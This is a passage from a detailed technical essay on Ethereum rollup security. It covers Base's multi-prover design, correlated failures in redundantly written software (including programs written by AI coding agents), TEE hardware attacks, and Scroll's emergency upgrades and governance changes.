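The intermediate roots reduce the work needed to dispute a claim. A prover defending a claim about 600 blocks has to prove all of them, but a challenger only has to prove the 30 blocks where the first error occurs, a twentieth of the work. The challenger can submit the dispute in one transaction. Under Base's previous system, a dispute could take dozens of transactions and hundreds of ETH in bonds, according to Base. The new bond can be small because nobody can post a claim without a proof that passes the contract's checks.

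At Azul's launch, a root with one proof still had to wait seven days, and engineers had to remove two older delays of 3.5 days each to make the one-day route possible. In Base's old system, the long wait gave challengers time to complete a dispute. Base now says the wait is meant to leave time to detect a faulty prover and disable it before anybody withdraws.

What happens in a conflict depends on which proofs contradict each other:

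| Conflict | What the contract does |
|---|---|
| A ZK proof contradicts a root that only a TEE signed | The ZK proof prevails, the root fails, and the challenger receives the proposer's bond |
| Two ZK proofs support different roots for the same blocks | It permanently disables the ZK verifier for all claims |
| Two TEE signatures support different roots for the same blocks | It permanently disables the TEE verifier for all claims |

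Base gives ZK proofs precedence because anybody can produce them, whereas TEE proofs depend on Amazon's hardware and Base's list of signers. This ranking reflects a judgement about who should have power, and does not mean the ZK prover has fewer bugs. L2BEAT still classifies Base as an optimistic rollup, since a root signed only by a TEE stands unless somebody disproves it.

### How safe the Azul design is

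Under the 1% assumptions, simply accepting any root that either system approves would let a false root through 1.99% of the time. The waiting period and the right to object reduce this, as long as someone always recomputes the roots and pays for a proof when one is wrong. A false root then generally gets through only if two of these three failures occur together: the TEE signs false roots, the ZK system can prove false roots, or the ZK system cannot prove true ones.

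- If the TEE signs a false root and the ZK system cannot prove the true one, nobody can challenge the claim.
- If the ZK system can prove a false root but not the true one, nobody can produce the contradictory proof that would disable it.
- If both the TEE and the ZK system accept false roots, an attacker could contradict a ZK proof to disable the ZK verifier, and then post a false root signed by the TEE.

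If the failures are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least two occur is again about 0.03%. By this calculation, Base gets the same protection against theft from two provers and a five-day wait as a two-of-three rule gets from three provers. The third case may be less dangerous than this assumes, because Base's own challenger can use a contradictory TEE signature to disable the TEE as well. The calculation also leaves out the people who can pause withdrawals.

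However, bugs found before launch show that this figure is fragile. Immunefi, a company that pays outsiders to look for flaws, ran a public competition on Azul's code from 21 April to 4 May, with up to $250,000 for critical bugs. Brainiac5 (2026), a participant, reported a mismatch between Base's rules and the program that the ZK prover runs. Ethereum has an instruction that returns the current price of one kind of data storage. Base does not use that storage, so its rules require the instruction to always return 1, but the ZK program did not follow this rule. An attacker could write an application that pays out only when the value is not 1. The ZK system would then prove a false root that includes the payout, and it could not prove the true root, which leaves the payout out. A single mistake would therefore cause two of the three failures, and no honest ZK proof could contradict the false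 one. Immunefi's competition page lists the report's severity as high.

Another report, *stale proofs in other games remain decisive* (silverologist, 2026), describes a flaw in what happens after a contradiction. Suppose Mallory uses a ZK flaw to post two false roots for different claims. A challenger contradicts one of them, and the contract disables the ZK verifier. The other claim keeps its accepted proof, and nobody can contradict it any more, because the contract would have to check a new ZK proof with the verifier it has just disabled. In silverologist's test, the second claim passed at the end of the waiting period. The competition rated the report low, even though it meant that a single ZK flaw could get a false root through the contract's automatic checks. People could still have stepped in, since Base's council and Coinbase together can block individual claims. silverologist proposed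 that the contract check again, at the end of the wait, whether the proofs behind each claim are still trusted.

A third report, Immunefi's *zk prover service hardcodes default intermediate root interval 10*, described ZK proving software that was hardcoded for intermediate roots every ten blocks, while the contract used another interval. The contract would have rejected every ZK challenge, leaving only the TEE to protect users. Normal operation would not have revealed the failure, because Base rarely needs a challenge. The reports on the alarm and the interval setting concern the connections between the provers and the contract, which a calculation based on each prover's failure rate leaves out. The competition caught these flaws before launch, but it also shows that using two provers adds new code that can go wrong.

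People still have considerable power over the proofs. Coinbase's multisig, which needs three of six signatures, controls the list of accepted TEE signers without the security council's approval. Each new signer needs a document from Amazon's hardware that identifies the program the signer runs, but L2BEAT points out that Coinbase can still change one of the two proof systems on its own. Under Buterin's proposal, such control would provide only one of two necessary votes, whereas on Base it would be enough to pass a false root if nobody challenged the root for five days.

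Acting together, the council and Coinbase can also replace the whole proof system without any delay. On 22 June 2026, the council approved an update to the programs that the verifiers accept. Coinbase approved it the next day, and it took effect 43 minutes later. Base's contracts can now detect a bug, as Stage 2 requires, but the rollup remains at Stage 1 because users get no time to leave before an upgrade.

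Having two provers has not prevented interruptions. Base normally posts a new root about every 48 minutes, but L2BEAT recorded none for 23 hours and 21 minutes on 8 and 9 October 2026. Anybody with a ZK prover could have posted one, but nobody did. Most roots carry only a TEE proof, so the ZK route is a reserve that somebody has to be ready to pay for and operate. Few people had a reason to do that during a one-day outage, but users with money to withdraw would have a much stronger reason if Base's service stopped for weeks.

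Base intends to close this gap by having the proposer request both proofs from the start, so every root could pass in a day. It also wants to add more zkVMs and eventually rely on ZK proofs alone.

### Plans beyond Base

Flashbots, a research company that works on how Ethereum's blocks are built, launched a working group in September 2025 to spread multi-prover systems to other rollups, according to notes by the L2 Interop Working Group. The group's goal, set out in its founding document, *Working Group to Accelerate L2 Multiproving*, is to make several provers the default for any rollup that holds a non-trivial amount of money. The group planned to start with prototypes for the two most common kinds of rollup software, Optimism's and Arbitrum's, which it said covered about 80% of the value on Ethereum's rollups. It hoped to later reach 90% with a single shared design. The early prototypes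 were to run on a separate bridge so that engineers could test them without risking the main deposits.

According to the document, a second prover can both keep a rollup running when the first one breaks and reject a false root that the first one accepts. The arithmetic above shows that a simple rule for two provers can't do both. If the contract requires both proofs, the second prover can't replace the first when it breaks, and if the contract accepts either proof, the second prover can't block a false root. To do both, a design needs a third prover, or a wait during which one prover can overrule the other, as on Base. The group had not settled such questions when it began, and its September call listed the best number of provers, how the system should keep running and who should pay as open questions.

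Many of these projects also use the same ZK prover. Base relies on SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*, a vendor's account, names Optimism, Arbitrum, Polygon, Mantle and Celo among SP1's other users. A rollup that adds SP1 gets a second check on its own proof system, but a flaw in SP1 would affect all the projects that use it at once.

There are plans to check Ethereum's own blocks with several zkVMs. Validators currently re-execute every block. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Gold (2025) proposed letting them choose to check about three proofs instead, each from a different zkVM running a different implementation of Ethereum's rules. The different implementations matter as much as the different zkVMs, because a mistake in a shared program, like the one in Base's ZK program, would lead all three zkVMs to prove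 the same wrong result.

Gold compares this with Ethereum today, where validators use software written by several teams so that a bug in one program does not affect them all. At first, few validators would rely on proofs. Once validators with most of the locked-up ETH were comfortable with them, Ethereum could raise the amount of computation in each block beyond what ordinary validators can re-execute. Rollups could later use the same proofs through a new function that contracts could call to have Ethereum check a rollup's execution. This is the mechanism behind Lehman's "native" rollups.

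The proposal leaves open how many of the three proofs must pass. Gold's target is for a zkVM to prove at least 99% of blocks within ten seconds, so each might be late for 1% of them. If the delays were independent, requiring all three proofs would leave about 214 of Ethereum's 7,200 daily blocks without enough proofs in time, and requiring two of three would leave about two. The two-of-three figure is probably higher in practice, because some blocks are hard for every zkVM. Buterin describes the main kind of liveness bug in these systems as a block with too many computations of a kind that is slow to prove. An attacker could create such blocks deliberately, and Gold expects future changes to Ethereum's rules to deal with them.

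Gold thought Ethereum could ship a first version in less than a year, which would have meant by July 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's later security schedule runs to the end of that year. *zkevm security foundations* (2025) asked zkVM teams to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. A system with 100 bits of security should take an attacker about 2^100 operations to cheat, and 128 bits makes this 268 million times harder. By the end of 2026, the teams must also formally argue that their way of combining many small proofs into one is safe. These targets cover the cryptographic design but not the chance that a circuit lacks an equation it needs, which is the reason to use several zkVMs.

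### Does a 0.03% risk make the council unnecessary?

With independent provers, a two-of-three rule cuts the chance of a theft from 1% to about 0.03%. This figure replaces *p*, the chance that the proof system fails, in Buterin's model of councils. By the earlier calculation, Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 when *p* is below 0.0024% if council members fail independently, or below 0.11% if there is also a 0.1% chance that the whole council fails together. At 0.03%, Stage 2 is therefore safer only in the second case.

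| Proof system | Stage 1, members fail independently | Stage 1, with a 0.1% chance that all fail together | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover (1%) | 0.040% | 0.14% | 1% |
| Two of three (0.03%) | 0.0035% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

With a single prover, the council makes users safer on either assumption about how its members fail. With three provers, Stage 1 is about nine times safer than Stage 2 if the members fail independently, but Stage 2 is more than three times safer if they sometimes all fail at once. The two stages are equally risky when the chance that the whole council fails together is about 0.026%, or one in 3,800. Existing councils have far too short a record to show whether their risk is above or below that level. Counting freezes as well as thefts, as Buterin's model does, would double *p* to about 0.06%, which is still between the two values.

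If each of the three provers had less than about a 0.28% chance of failing, Stage 2 would be safer even with a council whose members failed independently. If each had more than about a 1.9% chance, Stage 1 would be safer even with the 0.1% risk to the whole council. A team that is unsure about its council therefore gains more from improving its provers than from debating which stage to choose. Buterin similarly warns against rushing to Stage 2 at the expense of work on the proof system.

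All of this assumes that the three provers fail independently. If the chance that a single flaw let a false root past two of them were more than about 0.08%, *p* would rise above 0.11%, and Stage 1 would be safer under both assumptions about the council.

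## Do separate proof systems fail independently?

Separate proof systems probably don't fail independently. In tests since the 1980s, independently written programs have tended to fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. A rollup's provers may share even more than those programs did, including code, contracts and the keys that control upgrades. The 0.03% figure for a two-of-three rule comes from multiplying the provers' separate failure rates, so it is much too low if a single cause can break two of them.

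### The experiment of 1986

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voting rule accepts the majority's output. Its supporters assumed that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities.

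Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program took simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. A difference in any of 241 output values counted as a failure.

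Six of the programs never failed, and the worst handled 99% of the inputs correctly. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, because those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

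Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own, stricter experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that those experiments had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran that test on 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

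Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a group of three voting programs failed on 0.004%, an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 0.0001%, more than 30 times less often.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two programs chosen this way both fail on it is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ. The two programs therefore fail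 independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

Suppose the average failure rate is 1%. If every input is equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Now suppose that a tenth of the inputs are hard, with 10% of programs failing on each, and no program fails on the rest. The average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of inputs, ten times as many.

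One remedy is to develop the programs by different methods, so that they tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this lowers the chance of joint failure and could in theory make it lower than if the programs failed independently. In the example above, if one method produces errors only on one tenth of the inputs and another only on a different tenth, the two programs never fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers this pattern unlikely in practice. For two-of-three voting, the rule that Buterin recommends for rollups, Littlewood and Miller found no simple way to choose the best mix of methods without assumptions that nobody can check.

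Airbus and Boeing drew different conclusions from this research. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used separately written programs in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. No published report had blamed a catastrophic failure of a system built with separately written programs on its software design, but there was too little data to show how much the diversity had contributed.

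More testing is unlikely to show whether separate proof systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.01% takes about 46,000 trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. For rollups, the relevant trials are skilled attempts to prove something false, and there have been far fewer than 46,000 of those.

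### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

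Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

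Having programs vote in groups of three cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had caused 56% of all the failures. When most of the programs in a group made the same mistake, the group still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the prompt had little effect. Failures were more closely correlated on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, which are also the inputs an attacker would try first.

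Most of the 12 models were small or already old when the study appeared. Ron and colleagues tested newer models, and none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Programs written by better models may have fewer faults, but they could still share the ones that remain. A team that used one AI model to write both of a rollup's provers would probably get less protection than the number of provers suggests.

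### What two rollup provers may share

The students in 1986 shared a specification, a programming language and a supplied function for comparing numbers. Provers can share much more. Many apply the rollup's rules with code taken from an execution client, the software that runs Ethereum's transactions. The proofs also all go to contracts that somebody may be able to replace.

| Shared component | What one flaw could do | On Base |
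|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both provers confirm the same wrong result | Shared, since the chain has one set of rules |
| Program that applies the rules | Same | At least partly separate |
| Execution client inside that program | Same | Not stated in Base's description |
| Compiler and cryptographic libraries | Correct source code becomes a faulty program, or a forged signature passes | Not stated in Base's description |
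| Contract that combines the verdicts | A root passes without a valid proof | Shared |
| Upgrade key | Its holder replaces every prover | Shared, held by the council and Coinbase together |

A bug that Brainiac5 reported before launch is evidence that Base's programs are partly separate. The ZK prover's program used the wrong storage price, so the TEE would have signed a different root. Base also checks each kind of proof in a separate contract. A third contract combines their results, and each version of it has the addresses of the other two fixed, so replacing either verifier requires deploying a new version.

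However, Base moved the waiting period for withdrawals into the combining contract, so a bug there could now remove both the check on a root and the time people have to notice a false one. Adding more provers would not reduce this risk or the risk from the upgrade key.

Rollups also differ from the experiments because attackers choose the inputs. During the dispute over the 1986 results, Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several programs make similar mistakes at the same time. In a rollup, two provers that fail on the same block in different ways freeze withdrawals, whereas a theft requires both to accept the same false root. But a soundness flaw can let the attacker choose which false root to prove. An attacker who knows of a different missing equation in each prover may be able to find a false root that both accept,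 even though the two mistakes are unrelated.

An attacker also doesn't have to find both flaws at once. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* warns that an attacker could find a bug in one ZK system and keep it secret until a bug turns up in another. The risk therefore depends on whether both provers have an exploitable flaw during the same months or years, which is more likely when bugs take a long time to find.

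### Attacks on TEE hardware

The case for adding a TEE to a ZK prover is that TEE hardware fails for different reasons than the prover does. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how cheaply someone with physical access to a machine can break this hardware by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

- Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven, used a device that cost about $50 and defeated protections in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.
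- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000 and extracted the key with which an SGX machine vouches for the software it runs. Anyone with that key can sign false statements that look genuine.
- TEE.fail, from many of the same researchers, also cost less than $1,000 and extended this kind of attack to newer machines, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's equivalent protection for AI chips.

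Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That makes the products a poor fit for rollups, where the operator who might want to cheat may also have access to the machine.

None of the three attacks targeted Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the isolated machines that Base uses. An outsider would also need physical access to Amazon's servers, so users depend mainly on Amazon and on whoever controls the list of accepted signers. The attacks do not rely on missing equations, which supports using a TEE alongside a ZK prover. They are a strong argument against giving two votes to TEEs, even from different manufacturers, because the same technique worked on Intel's and AMD's machines.

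### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose that each proof system has a 1% chance of a soundness failure, as before, but a tenth of that chance comes from a cause that breaks all of them together. The shared cause then has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each system has a further 0.9% chance of failing on its own. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation does not come from any of the studies.

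Two systems fail together if the shared cause occurs (0.1%) or if both fail separately (0.009² ≈ 0.008%), so the chance that both fail is about 0.11%. With three systems, the chance that at least two fail separately is about 0.024%, and adding the shared cause brings the chance that at least two fail to about 0.12%.

| Rule | Theft risk if failures are independent | Theft risk if a tenth of the risk is shared |
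|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Two more provers would cut the risk about 30-fold if failures were independent. With the shared cause, they cut it by less than a fifth, because adding provers cannot bring the total risk below 0.1%.

The experiments give a rough idea of whether a tenth is reasonable. In the 1986 experiment, when one program failed on an input, a second program chosen at random also failed on it about 2% of the time. In the test by Ron and colleagues, the figure was roughly 15%. Proof systems may fail together less often if their designs differ more, or more often if they share code.

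The change is large enough to affect the choice of stage. With independent provers, Stage 2 was more than three times safer than Stage 1 if the whole council had a 0.1% chance of failing together. The shared cause raises the risk at Stage 2 from 0.03% to 0.12%. The risk at Stage 1 is 0.11% on the same assumption about the council, and only 0.007% if its members fail independently. Stage 1 is now safer in both cases, though only slightly in the first, where it becomes safer once the shared part exceeds about 8% of each prover's risk.

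The Stage 2 exception for detected bugs is also most likely to miss shared faults, since two provers that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. A Stage 1 council can act without a contradiction, but only if somebody notices the problem. Members who check the accounts with the same execution client as the provers could miss the same mistake, which would reduce or eliminate the advantage of Stage 1.

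### Are a ZK and an optimistic system more independent than two ZK systems?

Buterin claims that ZK and optimistic systems share few bugs. Neither he nor anyone in the studies above has measured this, but Littlewood and Miller's theory supports the general idea. A missing equation in a ZK circuit has no direct counterpart in an optimistic system that settles disputes by running one instruction on Ethereum, and validity proofs have no dispute rules that could contain mistakes.

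The argument is weaker for mistakes above the level of the proof technique. Both systems have to apply the same rollup rules, and if they use the same program to do so, a bug in it can make both accept the same wrong root. A similar problem appeared in the experiment with coding agents, where programs in Pascal, Python and Rust contained errors from the same misunderstanding of geometry, which had nothing to do with the language.

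Buterin's case for an optimistic system that settles disputes with a second ZK system has a similar gap. It assumes that a soundness failure in one ZK system will rarely coincide with a liveness failure in the other. If both systems had run Base's ZK program, its storage-price mistake would have caused both failures. The first system would have proved the false root, and a challenger using the second could not have proved the true one. Under Buterin's two-of-three rule, the false root would have passed after seven days, even with a correct TEE voting against it.

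His claim is therefore plausible for bugs in the proof machinery. It would hold more generally if the two systems also used different implementations of the rollup's rules, as in Gold's proposal for Ethereum. In 1986, Knight and Leveson suggested a more deliberate approach. They pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could break several components at once and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make the components different.

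### Should the effort go elsewhere?

A rival view is that teams should make one prover very reliable through formal verification instead of combining several unreliable ones. Correlated failures strengthen this case. If three provers each had an independent 1% risk of failure, a single verified prover would have to be about 34 times safer than any one of them to match their two-of-three vote. If a tenth of that risk were shared, it would only have to be about eight times safer. A single prover also costs less to run, and there is no second prover to give a conflicting result on a true root.

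But a mathematical proof that a circuit matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. It also covers only the parts that engineers have included. For example, the model by zkSecurity and Matter Labs covers the rules for forced transactions, blacklists and upgrades, but not the provers. Its software also searches for violations only up to a limited size.

The leading advocates of using several provers also want formal verification. Buterin is counting on it to make TEEs unnecessary, and Gold lists it with audits and bug bounties as the ways to establish trust in Ethereum's own ZK software. Verification reduces the risk within each prover, and using several provers protects against the errors it misses. If money is short, the arithmetic favours verifying whatever the provers share before paying for a fourth or fifth prover.

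A more radical option is the native rollup, in which Ethereum's validators would either re-execute the rollup's blocks or verify proofs of them. The rollup's safety would rest on software that many more people examine, and a serious bug in that software would threaten Ethereum itself, giving the whole community a reason to repair the damage. However, if validators relied on zkVM proofs, as in Gold's plan, it would still matter whether those proofs fail independently, because a shared flaw could affect every native rollup at once.

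Many rollups' rules also differ from Ethereum's, as one reply in the discussion of *Native rollups* pointed out. On Ethereum, a transaction from an account without enough money makes the whole block invalid, while rollups often prefer to accept the block and let the transaction do nothing. Base differs by fixing the storage price at 1, and a rollup that kept this rule could not use Ethereum's function unmodified. Rollups also have to decompress the data they post and turn it into blocks. Ethereum's function might not cover this step, in which case each rollup would still need its own code for it, and a bug in that code could produce a false root even if Ethereum checked every transaction correctly.

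## What happened when live proof systems turned out to be flawed?

In most known cases, a well-meaning researcher found the flaw first and a small group repaired it within a few weeks. But in June 2026, a thief used forged proofs to take about $1.7 million from the rollup Taiko.

### Optimism's return to trusted roots

OP Mainnet opened its fraud proofs to everyone on 10 June 2024. On 16 August, the Optimism Foundation switched off the open system because it had bugs. According to L2BEAT, the foundation's own multisig controlled the switch, so the change needed neither the council's signatures nor a vote.

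The switch let the foundation shut outsiders out at once. Otherwise, anyone could have kept using the flawed dispute rules until the council and the foundation had signed a repair. But shutting outsiders out exposed users to the kind of bribery attack that L2BEAT later described. By January 2025 anyone could submit fraud proofs again.

### Four emergency repairs at Scroll

Scroll's record is unusually detailed because its security council published a report after each emergency upgrade. Scroll uses validity proofs, and in April 2025 it replaced its own circuits with OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom. Axiom warned Scroll on 17 April that OpenVM had a soundness flaw. Scroll completed the upgrade on 22 April and then ran for at least three days on a proof system that it knew to be unsound.

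Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025) explains the mistake. The circuit imitates a processor and has to check that every number stays within its allowed range. One of these numbers is the program counter, which determines the next instruction. Because a loop miscounted its steps, the circuit allowed the top part of the program counter eight bits instead of six, so a dishonest prover could choose two bits freely. Nobody worked out exactly how to use this to steal funds. The fix changed one line, and the council installed it on 25 April, eight days after the warning.

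The same upgrade had introduced a second flaw, which auditors missed and a bug bounty hunter reported on 22 April. An attacker could craft a withdrawal that made Scroll's own messaging contract on Ethereum send a forced transaction. The rollup would have treated that transaction as coming from a trusted contract, so the attacker could have minted any amount of ETH. The proof would still have been valid, since the minting followed the rollup's rules as written. Scroll paused the forced-transaction contract the same day, which protected the money but left users unable to bypass the operator for three days. Scroll also runs a program that compares deposits with newly minted coins and stops accepting roots if they do not match, so an attacker would probably not have got the money out to Ethereum. The council installed the fix before any outside firm had fully audited it.

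The next warning came on 3 May, when the team behind Plonky3, a library that supplies part of OpenVM's cryptography, reported that it had found two flaws in the library's verifier. To check a large table of numbers, this verifier repeatedly folds the table to half its size, using random numbers that the prover cannot predict, and adds further tables along the way. It should have multiplied each added table by a new random factor but did not, so a dishonest prover could choose errors in one table that cancelled errors in another. The verifier also skipped a check on the result of the last fold.

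The repair changed the key that identifies Scroll's circuit, so Scroll needed a new verifier contract on Ethereum. According to the Scroll Security Council, the developers tested the new circuits until 20 May, the council checked them on 23 and 24 May, and Scroll installed the contract on 26 May, 23 days after the warning.

Both reports say that nobody could have meaningfully exploited the soundness flaws, because only Scroll's own machines could order transactions and submit proofs. That is a good reason to think outsiders could not have stolen anything. But validity proofs are also supposed to protect users from the operator, and until the repairs they did not fully protect anyone from Scroll or from a thief who had broken into its machines. Without a council or some other override, the flaws would have remained for as long as the contract was in use. Both reports promised a system with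 several provers, but in October 2026 L2BEAT's page on Scroll still described only ZK proofs.

The other two emergencies were liveness failures. According to Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025), Scroll's provers stopped working on 8 August 2025 because of a bug in the program they ran. Withdrawals had to wait for a fix, but no money was at risk.

In mid-February 2026 a researcher known as revofusion reported a bug that could have had the same effect. Ethereum's built-in function ecPairing accepts only elliptic curve points that belong to a certain group. Scroll's operator enforced this rule, but the prover's program did not. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) describes a kind of input for which the operator would return 0 and the prover 1. The two would then have computed different roots, and Scroll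 could not have accepted any new ones. Unlike the soundness flaws, this bug seems to have been one that any user could trigger, since any contract can call the function. The council installed the fix on 23 February and published the code only afterwards.

A program that cannot prove the true result may prove a false one instead, as with Base's storage price. So, in principle, whoever controlled Scroll's prover could have proved a root in which the invalid check had succeeded.

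ZKsync had a flaw in the same function. According to its *Incident Report* (2025), somebody reported on 27 July 2025 that a malicious validator could forge the function's execution and pass invalid inputs as valid. Auditors had reviewed the code. ZKsync installed an emergency upgrade, first on its main chain and then on others that use its software, and reported no attack. The two rollups had made different mistakes in the same function. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this if some parts of a task are harder than others for every programmer, but two cases are not much evidence for it.

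All of these repairs took less time than the thirty days' notice that Stage 2 requires. The Stage 2 exception for bugs that the contracts detect would not have applied, because nobody had submitted contradictory proofs. ZKsync now distinguishes upgrades that fix a flaw before anyone exploits it from those that respond to an active threat (ZKsync Security Council, *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades*, 2026).

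### How Scroll dissolved its council

Less than two months after the February repair, Scroll proposed to abolish the council that had carried it out. Scroll's *Governance Update* (2026) argued that Scroll had used the council too little in recent quarters to justify its cost, and that the software was mature, thoroughly audited and maintained by the engineers who built it. If the council agreed, a new "Scroll Admin" multisig would take control of the main contracts within ten days. Scroll said it still valued security councils and would look for a structure "better adapted to current market conditions".

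According to yyctrader (2026), in *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount*, the value held on Scroll had fallen by 96% by the time it proposed cutting the council, from $585 million in October 2024 to $24 million. EtherFi, the application that brought in the most fees, had announced in February that it was moving its accounts to OP Mainnet. The fee increases that the council could not monitor had also cost users more than $50,000 the week before the proposal.

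The fall in value weakens the case for paying a council. If a council cut the yearly chance of losing everything by one percentage point, it would save users an average of $5.85 million a year at the 2024 peak, but only $240,000 at the 2026 level. Scroll's post did not include the council's cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with these savings. The argument from low use is weaker, because the council had installed four emergency upgrades in the ten months to February 2026. The council was also meant to stop the team from misusing the contracts, and a council that does this well may never have to act.

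Three delegates objected on the forum. Eureka wanted a formal vote and asked why Scroll had not considered a smaller or cheaper council, who would sign for the new multisig, how many signatures it would need, and whether any signer was independent of the Scroll Foundation. Another delegate wrote that the decision seemed to have been made already and called it a significant step back for security and decentralisation. A third, alexsotodigital, thought Scroll was turning from neutral infrastructure into a company's product. He accepted that this might be sensible but warned that builders would not know what kind of system they were relying on.

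A vote could not have settled the matter anyway. L2BEAT, then a delegate, had noted in early 2025 that Scroll's token holders had no concrete control over the foundation or the contracts. Their onchain votes are still only advisory, because they cannot carry out any change.

The change took effect on 1 June 2026, well after the ten days Scroll had planned. L2BEAT's *Scroll* records that a four-member multisig run by Scroll's team replaced the independent 12-member council, and that approval now takes three signatures instead of nine. The multisig can replace the core contracts immediately, so users have no exit window, and L2BEAT lowered Scroll from Stage 1 to Stage 0. Users can still force transactions through Ethereum, but this can take up to seven days, and in that time three signers could change the contract that is supposed to pay the users.

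### The verifier flaw of November 2026

The team has since repaired the proof system on its own. Scroll's *Announcement* scheduled a new version of OpenVM for 25 June, 24 days after the council ended. The new version tightened the circuit's equations in several places, including the parts that compute hashes and those that check one proof inside another.

The next upgrade, to OpenVM 2.0 in late September, probably introduced a more dangerous flaw. The verifier on Ethereum did not properly tie each proof to the prover's claim, which includes the new state root and a fingerprint of the withdrawals it allows. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026), which summarises Scroll's own report, explains that an attacker could have reused a valid proof with new inputs. Reusing one with a false list of withdrawals could have emptied the contract.

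The attacker would also have needed a way to submit the proof. Normally only Scroll's own prover can do this, but if the contract accepts no new root for seven days, it enters "enforced batch mode", in which anyone can submit one. This mode protects users from an operator that freezes the rollup, but a long outage would have given any attacker access to the flawed verifier. A bug like the one from February, which let outsiders stop the proofs, could have been used to cause such an outage. The seven-day limit also meant that Scroll could not stop accepting roots for as long as the repair took. According to Scroll, the mode never opened.

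A bug bounty hunter reported the flaw on 3 November, and Scroll registered a repaired verifier seven days later, on 10 November. The soundness repairs of 2025 had taken eight and 23 days, so losing the council did not slow Scroll down. But no outsider had to approve the new code in November, whereas in 2025 the council's members had checked each fix independently before signing it. Without an override, the rollup would have had to keep using a verifier that accepted false roots from anyone with the prover's permission.

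Scroll also reviewed the period when the flaw was live and found that the contract had accepted roots for 748 batches, all with regular proofs. Outsiders can repeat this kind of check because the data needed to recompute the rollup's balances is on Ethereum.

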